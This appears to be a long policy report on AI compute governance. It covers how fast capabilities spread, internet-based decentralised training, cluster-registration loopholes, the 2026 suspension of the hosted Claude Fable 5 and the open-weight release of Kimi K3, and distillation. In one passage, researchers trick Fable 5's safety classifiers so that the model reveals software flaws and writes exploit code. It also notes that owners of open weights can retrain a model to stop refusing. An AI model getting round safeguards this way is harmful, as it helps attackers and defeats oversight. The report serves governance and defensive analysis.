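They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who starts at the same sum and multiplies it by 3.57 each year. The table applies their formula to four dates, with a starting compute of 10^20 FLOP. The last column uses the logarithmic measure of error described at the start to convert the difference in error into how much more probability the leader's model gives to the right next token.

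| Years | Leader's budget | Difference in error | Higher probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9% |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 3% |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader spends hundreds of thousands of times as much by the tenth year. Gundlach and colleagues place the start for a $1,000 budget in 2017. With an older estimate of how quickly compute reduces error, the peak comes after about ten years, so the timing is uncertain even if the general shape is right.

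Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions favor the small developer. They assume that it gets every new method immediately and learns from the same kind of text as the leader, and that the leader gains nothing from better data of its own or from training that goes beyond imitating text. They say they are unsure whether the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data that other models generated, both of which have become important at the frontier.

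Small differences in average error can also hide large differences in ability. Very few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so being unable to add raises a model's average error only slightly. Long tasks magnify small weaknesses. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task in about 61 per cent of attempts, while one at 95 per cent succeeds in about 8 per cent. In competitive settings such as hacking, the weaker side can lose nearly every time because the stronger side looks for situations its opponent handles badly.

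Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. Among commercial models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best got closer to the overall leader on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. The comparison by price is more informative about buying access to a model than about training one. Running costs have fallen especially fast, and Gundlach and colleagues take ninefold a year as a conservative figure.

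If they are right, restricting total compute will not keep frontier abilities scarce for long. They suggest that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms or new research instead, and one proposed treaty would restrict research directly. Their argument matters less for dangers that arise at a fixed level of ability, because a small developer can eventually reach that level whether or not they are right.

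### The time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, expects capabilities to spread and argues against relying on keeping dangerous models away from everyone who might misuse them. She considers it more realistic, and less authoritarian, to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability (*Helen Toner*, interview on The Cognitive Revolution). Restriction becomes more authoritarian as training costs fall, because a rule against training a certain kind of model affects only a few companies at first but would eventually have to reach anyone who can rent eight chips.

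How long the buffer lasts depends on whose access is the concern. At the price Vergnes paid for computation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $66 million, ignoring the extra difficulty of a large run. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, training an equivalent model would cost $6.6 million after 1.6 years, which many companies could afford, and $1,000 after nearly eight years. If methods instead improved 60-fold every year, those times would be about six months and two and a half years.

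Those calculations assume the newcomer has to train a model. The buffer ends earlier if someone steals the weights or publishes a comparable model, and open-weight models have usually followed the frontier much faster than training costs have fallen. Chip controls can lengthen the buffer by making training more expensive, even if they cannot prevent it permanently.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They look for ways to avoid harmful use, defend against it and repair the damage afterwards. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer could give hospitals and electricity companies early access so they can fix their systems first. Banks could practise restoring records from backups. These measures also protect against attackers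 who don't use AI, so they are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar "governance window", in which trusted organisations can study powerful models before everyone has them. They note that the same period lets a small group accumulate power. This period helps only if outsiders learn that the capability exists, but a company might keep the capability secret for commercial reasons or fail to notice it.

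Some defences take longer to build than any likely buffer would allow. Factories run industrial computers for decades and often cannot update them without stopping production. Biological weapons are even harder to defend against, because nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that does not yet exist. Governments would have to spend the time on general protection, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and improving the ventilation of public buildings.

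## Training large models over the internet

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on machines in different countries, connected by ordinary internet links. These models are far behind the frontier, but they matter because most plans for monitoring AI training assume that a large run needs a large data centre.

A company can use these methods to link its own data centres, and strangers can use them to pool their machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls the company's version "distributed" training and the strangers' version "decentralised", and says that policy discussions often confuse the two.

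### Why the chips sit in one building

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the work. They can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the data, put different layers on different chips, or split a single matrix multiplication among several chips. All three methods need constant communication between chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second.

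Internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links between servers in a data centre, where 50 gigabytes a second is a normal speed. Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet and published in 2026, has 72 billion parameters, which take up 144 GB at 2 bytes each. Sending them once takes about 3 seconds at that data centre speed, but 3.2 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Conventional training needs a transfer of about this size after every step. Covenant-72B's machines took about 40 seconds to compute a step, so with conventional training over such a connection they would have been idle for more than 99 per cent of the time.

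Conventional training also makes every chip wait for the slowest one. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A data centre can replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved copy of the model. Volunteers' machines disconnect without warning and may never reconnect, and a conventional program would have to restart each time.

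### Many steps, one exchange

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, called inner steps.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
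4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting weights, and the next round begins.

The last step is called the outer update. In its simplest form it is

new weight = old weight − α × average difference,

where α sets the size of the update. Suppose a weight starts the round at 1.0, and training moves it to 1.3 at one site and 1.1 at another. The differences are −0.3 and −0.1, and their average is −0.2. With α = 1, both sites start the next round at 1.2, the plain average of their two results. DiLoCo's designers got better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one.

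The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from ordinary training, but the drift seems to do little harm even over fairly long rounds. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts communication 500-fold.

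Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each site saves the changes it did not send and adds most of them to the next round's, so a small but steady change is eventually sent. In training Covenant-72B, compression and the use of 30 inner steps per round together reduced the data each site sent about 4,400-fold.

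Lidin and colleagues report that sites computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. They give the connection limits as 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but an exchange at those speeds would take much longer than 70 seconds. A compressed update for the whole model is about 2 GB, and a site had to download the updates of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The connections were probably several times faster than the stated limits, and faster than most home connections.

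Adding sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested the method with close to that many sites, and the loss seems to be smaller for larger models.

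### One company with several sites

Large developers want to spread training over several sites mainly because of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place but easier to find across several counties or states. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google had already used more than one data centre to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between them. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

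Google's newest version of the method, Decoupled DiLoCo, mainly addresses hardware failures. In earlier versions, all the sites had to finish a round together, so one broken chip could delay them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner keeps training while it sends pieces of its model to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The model has 24 pieces, and the learners exchange one at every step, so the traffic is small and steady. The syncer can proceed with an update from a single learner, but it uses any spare time to wait for others. Updates from learners that have processed more text count for more, and a learner that drops out receives the current weights when it returns.

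In a test with two kinds of chip running at different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 per cent when the syncer never waited for slower learners. The short wait brought the score back to 37.0 per cent and left no chips idle.

To test the method against failures, the team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight learners, the system spent 88 per cent of the available chip time on useful work. Conventional training reached 58 per cent, even when it could drop the failed chips and continue. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text, 69.8 against 69.7 per cent. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives 27 per cent for conventional training, but that figure is for training that stops completely at each failure.

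The failures were simulated, but Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The regions exchanged data at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and Douillard writes that training finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same links. In published comparisons with conventional training, the method produced equally good models at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. These models are small compared with frontier models, for which developers would benefit most from the method.

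This kind of training does little to hide a developer, since its data centres are still large and easy to find. A regulator who measures each site separately could underestimate how much computing a training run uses, but could ask the company for the total.

### Strangers pooling machines

The American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 machines spread across continents, each with eight H100s. The machines used DiLoCo, taking 100 training steps between exchanges, and sent their updates as 8-bit numbers. The company had to approve participants. The model has 10 billion parameters and scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, an older and smaller model trained with about 1.4 times as much compute, scored 41.7 per cent.

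For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve the reasoning of an existing 32-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. Scattered machines are well suited to generating the trial answers used in this training because they can work for a while with slightly outdated weights and send back only text. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the use of scattered machines may not be the cause. Epoch AI reports that the company went back to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3.

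Covenant-72B was, according to its developers, the largest run of this kind when they published it in March 2026. It was "permissionless", meaning anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A blockchain, a public ledger like the one behind Ethereum, recorded the participants, and the system rewarded them for useful work. Because some might cheat, a checking program tested whether each contribution lowered the model's error on a small sample of text. It gave a bad score to contributions that helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, a sign of copying. It selected at most 20 contributions per round and averaged 16.9. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

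| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, each with 8 H100s |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 per round, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330, mostly with consumer cards |

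The totals for Nous Research's Consilience and for Pluralis-8B come from the rule of thumb for training compute. The total for Covenant-72B comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed a server with at least eight B200 GPUs, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, though people can rent one. The project in effect joined about 20 small data centres rather than home computers.

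Its results are close to those of two centrally trained models of similar size, LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and K2 from the open research project LLM360.

| Test (per cent correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

LLaMA-2-70B took about 1.75 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so Covenant-72B looks efficient on these scores. But its developers could use better training text than Meta had in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. After further training as chatbots, Covenant-72B did better than K2 on a test of competition mathematics (26.3 against 19.1 per cent) and much worse on school arithmetic problems (63.9 against 79.0). The scores are good evidence that scattered training can produce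 a sound model, but measuring how much it reduces the model's quality would require training the same model on the same text in one data centre.

Pluralis-8B comes closer to strangers pooling home computers. A gaming card cannot hold a whole model of this size while training it, so the company Pluralis Research divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each participant one. Participants passed intermediate results from stage to stage, compressed to about a hundredth of their usual size. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days of training. Avraham and colleagues report that the model's error stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model.

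The pooled hardware was 63 per cent as efficient as H100s in one place. The published speed of 170,000 tokens a second implies that about 26 H100s in a data centre could have done the job equally fast, so hundreds of contributors did the work of three or four ordinary AI servers. The engineering is impressive, but enormous numbers of home cards would have to join to make a meaningful contribution to training frontier models.

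### How far it can grow

Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the Colossus 2 data centre could do all the computation for Covenant-72B's training in about nine minutes. Covenant-72B's training used about 1/200 of the computation set as the American reporting threshold in 2023.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the training compute of the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But from INTELLECT-1 at the end of 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest run rose eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not narrow, although two runs are too few to establish a trend.

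Epoch AI expects the main difficulty to be collecting enough chips, not internet speed, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to reduce communication. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many people might contribute. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

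These comparisons suggest that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The range is wide because participation depends on people's motives. Folding@home relied on goodwill, while Bitcoin pays its miners. The Bitcoin figure also doesn't measure how many existing machines could train AI, because most mining chips can do only the mining calculation. Someone would have to buy AI chips instead. Covenant-72B and similar projects pay contributors, but they compete with cloud companies that will rent the same chips for ordinary work. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

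### What a limit on cluster size would miss

A government can limit the total computation in a training run or require owners to register any cluster above a certain size. It needs the register to enforce the limit, because it cannot check runs it doesn't know about. Biden's 2023 order, for example, covered clusters that exceeded a set speed and whose machines shared a very fast network. Several small sites training one model over internet links would not have counted as one cluster under that definition.

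Rahman concluded from a model that a well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using only sites too small to require registration, though the hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost billions of dollars. Rahman also estimated that such a run would produce an AI model only about as good as one that a single data centre could train with a fifth of the computation. The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier development and has proposed a draft treaty with a much lower limit on the size of unregistered clusters.

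The known decentralised runs were public, and their organisers are companies that a court could reach. Pluralis ran a central service that admitted each machine, and it saved copies of the model on its own computers. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a centre would have no obvious way to shut it down and nobody to hold responsible, but they add that no training project had yet become fully decentralised. They also see benefits in pooled training, which could reduce the power of a few companies and let organisations such as hospitals or carmakers contribute to a model without handing over private data.

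A training run spread over many sites needs more chips than the same run at one site, because it is less efficient. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips already counts connected sites together, but only when the supplier knows they are connected.

### Proposed responses

Rahman rates six possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and against states. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

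| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistle-blowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

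**Memory limits.** Existing definitions of a cluster consider only its speed. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the usual form of DiLoCo, each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so limiting a site's memory limits the size of the model. A developer could divide the model among sites, as Pluralis did, but this is less efficient and requires more sites. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of an unregistered run of 10^25 FLOP by about half.

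A limit at this level would cover each server in the Covenant-72B run, since eight B200s have more than 1,400 GB of memory, but not a home computer or a server with eight H100s. It would also cover many universities that have done nothing suspicious. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments could lower the permitted size of unregistered clusters if a memory limit proved too weak, but notes that this would make tracking clusters harder and more intrusive. Chipmakers keep adding memory to each chip, so a fixed limit would apply to smaller and smaller groups of machines.

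Internet providers could monitor their networks for traffic patterns typical of training. Most traffic is encrypted, so they cannot read its contents, and DiLoCo reduces the volume of training traffic to a level that many households reach. Barnett warns that competent adversaries might defeat such monitoring, and Rahman does not recommend it. A cap on connection speeds would slow training more reliably, but it would also slow video calls and downloads for everyone.

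A register that tracks each chip from the factory would show where the hardware is, even if its owner spreads it across many sites. Location checks would make it harder to move chips secretly. This response most directly addresses training over the internet, which needs more chips than ordinary training. It would work less well for chips already sold, some of which cannot support location checks. New methods also let developers mix old and new chips in one training run, so unregistered chips would stay useful for longer.

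A secret training run spread across hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. The American securities regulator pays whistle-blowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and in 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a similar programme for reports of chip smuggling. Rewards take effect immediately and need no new hardware, but they have little effect in a country whose government runs the project and can punish informers.

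Investigators can also trace purchases, since a private company would have trouble hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in spending. By inspecting one suspected site, they could find evidence of the others. Rahman advises inspecting several sites at the same time, because the newest training methods keep working after some machines drop out. A government that conceals its own purchases is harder to catch, as Iraq's secret enrichment programme showed, and a small AI site looks much like any other server room.

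## Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a hosted and a published model

Limits on chips and clusters can prevent or delay a training run, but they do little to restrict a model that already exists. How far anyone can still restrict it depends mostly on where its weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's machines, and users reach the model over a network. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

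The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model on 9 June 2026. On 27 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which by Moonshot's figures is nearly as capable. A letter from the American government led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for every user in one evening. In November two congressional committees were still recommending where Americans should stop using Chinese open-weight models, and by then Kimi K3's weights had been publicly available for more than three months.

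### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Anthropic's partners for defensive computer security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. The classifiers run alongside the model on the provider's machines, so a user can try to trick them but cannot delete them.

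Researchers at Amazon found a way to trick them. When prompted in a certain way, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

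At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The last reply came at 9:58 pm, and a minute later the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

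Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. By Anthropic's account, the bypass had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. In later tests, eight other models produced the same demonstration of an exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an obvious interest in the result. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a danger as grave as Sacks described.

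Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covered both exports abroad and access by foreigners in the United States. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

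Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to assign staff to work with the testers. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The proposed scale rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others can find it.

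The ban and the repair were both possible because Anthropic and a few cloud companies hosted every authorised copy of the model. One decision reached all users within hours, and so did the new classifier. The same arrangement made the ban very broad, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, including people using the models to protect computer systems.

### Is using a model an export?

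The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS, the department's export-control bureau, tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because it might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

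The regulation applies to a limited set of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern some factual basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

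Lawyers also dispute whether anything left the country. A user of Fable 5 sends and receives text, while the weights stay where they were. BIS exempted such remote use in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. Under a 2016 BIS rule, having access to a technology does not by itself count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

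Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He thinks the weights fit export law best, but a control on them alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem, rather than ordinary users. He also considers whether an individual answer could be a controlled export, for example if it contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool. That theory matches the danger the government described, but it would justify blocking only certain answers, not the whole model.

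On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew it a week later, which restored the company's access but did not settle whether the department may issue such an order again.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July before publishing the weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 groups of weights, called experts. It uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far.

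Kimi K3's licence lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, with limits for large companies. Under the main limit, a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models and its total revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026). The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, only required big companies to display the model's name. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", not "open source", and "open source" usually implies no such restrictions.

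On the day K3 was released, seven providers were selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The American computer maker Dell lists it for one of its servers. Feng reports that Alibaba had adapted K3 to its own chips and that a system based on Huawei's processors could also run it, so users do not need Nvidia hardware.

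It is harder to establish how many people have copied the file. The main version of Kimi K2 had more than 400,000 downloads in a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025). Such counts include repeat downloads by the same person and leave out copies shared by other routes.

Moonshot can filter requests on its own service, but it cannot filter requests to a copy on someone else's machine. The owner of a copy can also train it further so that it stops refusing certain requests. If researchers found a dangerous weakness in K3 like the one reported in Fable 5, Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but people with the old one could keep using it.

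### Storing, copying and deleting the weights

The size of a model's file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers often reduce each weight to 4 bits to run a model, which lowers quality only slightly if they prepare for it during training, as Moonshot did. At 4 bits each, two trillion weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Downloading them over a fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours.

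Kimi K3 is somewhat larger. At exactly 4 bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 TB. Its format adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 TB, and some parts of the model use more bits per weight. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) measured the published files at about 1.56 TB. They would take about 3.5 hours to download on the same line and would fit on a 2 TB drive.

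A hosted model is also a file, and a thief who gained access to it could copy it like any other. The provider can slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. The limit can still leave room for normal use because users need only text, which takes very little bandwidth. At 1 megabit a second, copying 1 TB would take about three months, which gives the provider time to notice.

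Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for an unreleased model. Training makes many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals in case of a failure. An engineer could have taken one of these copies before inspectors arrived. A government that deleted a dangerous model would therefore have trouble convincing a rival that it had.

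Nuclear inspectors rely on accounting for material, but this method can't detect a copied model because copying a file leaves the original intact. An inspector can compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of a known model, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. The inspector can confirm that a particular drive holds the model, but showing that no drive does would require searching every drive in the world and being able to read all of them.

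### From thousands of chips to thirty-two

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3, or how many. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the efficiency assumed earlier for 8-bit arithmetic, a run of that size would occupy about 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

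Running K3 takes far fewer chips. vLLM is a widely used free program for running language models, and its guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, which are older and have less memory, and had a working service 11 minutes after starting the software.

| Task | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 H100s for 100 days | $14 million |
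| Running K3 on older chips | 32 H100s | $64 an hour |
| Running K3 on newer chips | 8 B300s | $72 an hour |

The training cost assumes Hyperstack's rental price of $2 an hour per chip and leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff and data, so Moonshot spent more. The price for eight B300s is Runpod's rental rate. A group that couldn't afford to train such a model could still spend a few hundred dollars to rent the hardware to run it for an afternoon.

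Serving many people at once takes more hardware. The eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory, and the weights take up two-thirds of it. The rest has to hold the data the model stores for every conversation in progress, which grows with the length of the text. Runpod therefore offers 128,000 tokens of context on one such machine, although K3 can handle a million, and warns that few people can use it at once. vLLM recommends several machines for commercial traffic.

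SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured a peak of 12,566 tokens a second per chip in August tests, counting both the tokens the model read and those it wrote. At that speed, a service handling a trillion tokens a day would need at least 920 chips, and more to cope with busy hours.

Long tasks also increase the hardware needed. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and for a hard problem that reasoning can be very long. At 50 tokens a second, a million tokens take 5.6 hours. Someone who wants the best of 1,000 attempts of that length can wait most of a year for one copy to make them in sequence, or pay for enough machines to make them at the same time. Chip controls therefore still affect how much a foreign company or army can do with a published model, though they cannot stop it from using the model at all.

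Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters, which is much harder than monitoring training. A cluster that held all of K3 in fast memory would narrowly exceed Rahman's proposed limit of 1,280 GB for unregistered clusters. But compressing the weights to 3 bits each would reduce them to about 1,050 GB, with some loss of quality, and most open-weight models are already smaller than that.

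### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests of ability to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's scores beside those of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which allows a more recent comparison.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
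| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 49.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 66.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 55.7 |

K3 beat Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 non-vision tests for which Moonshot gives both scores, 48 days after Fable 5 came out. It beat Opus 4.8 on 33 of 35. By these figures, K3, which anyone could download at the end of July, was better than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers had to fall back on in June.

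The comparison probably overstates K3's performance relative to Fable 5's. Moonshot chose the tests and ran many of them itself. Some of K3's wins also result from Anthropic's safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and this happened on 35 per cent of the tasks in a programming test that K3 won by 42 to 35. The 48-day lag is also measured from public release, and Anthropic had shown an earlier Mythos model to selected users months before. Several months is a safer estimate of the lag than seven weeks, but either leaves a short adaptation buffer.

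Models that can run on a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card performed about as well as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the practical delay could be longer, because small models may do better on tests than in ordinary use. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold about 60 billion parameters at this precision, or 2 per cent of K3's total.

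K3 fits on a home computer's drive but would run very slowly there. For each token, the computer would have to read about 55 GB of active weights, which would take 5.5 seconds on a fast drive that reads 10 GB a second. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half, and K3 usually generates many more tokens than that before it answers. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up somewhat.

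### Distillation

A competitor can learn from a hosted model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model on the answers in the ordinary way.

Distillation works best when the new model, the student, is trained on all the teacher's probabilities. After the words "the ship sailed into the", a teacher might give "harbour" a probability of 0.6 and "port" 0.3. A student trained on both numbers learns that the two words are nearly interchangeable. Hosted services usually return only the chosen word, so an outsider needs many more examples to train a student to the same level. Because K3's weights are published, anyone can compute all its probabilities privately, which makes it a convenient teacher for models small enough to run at home.

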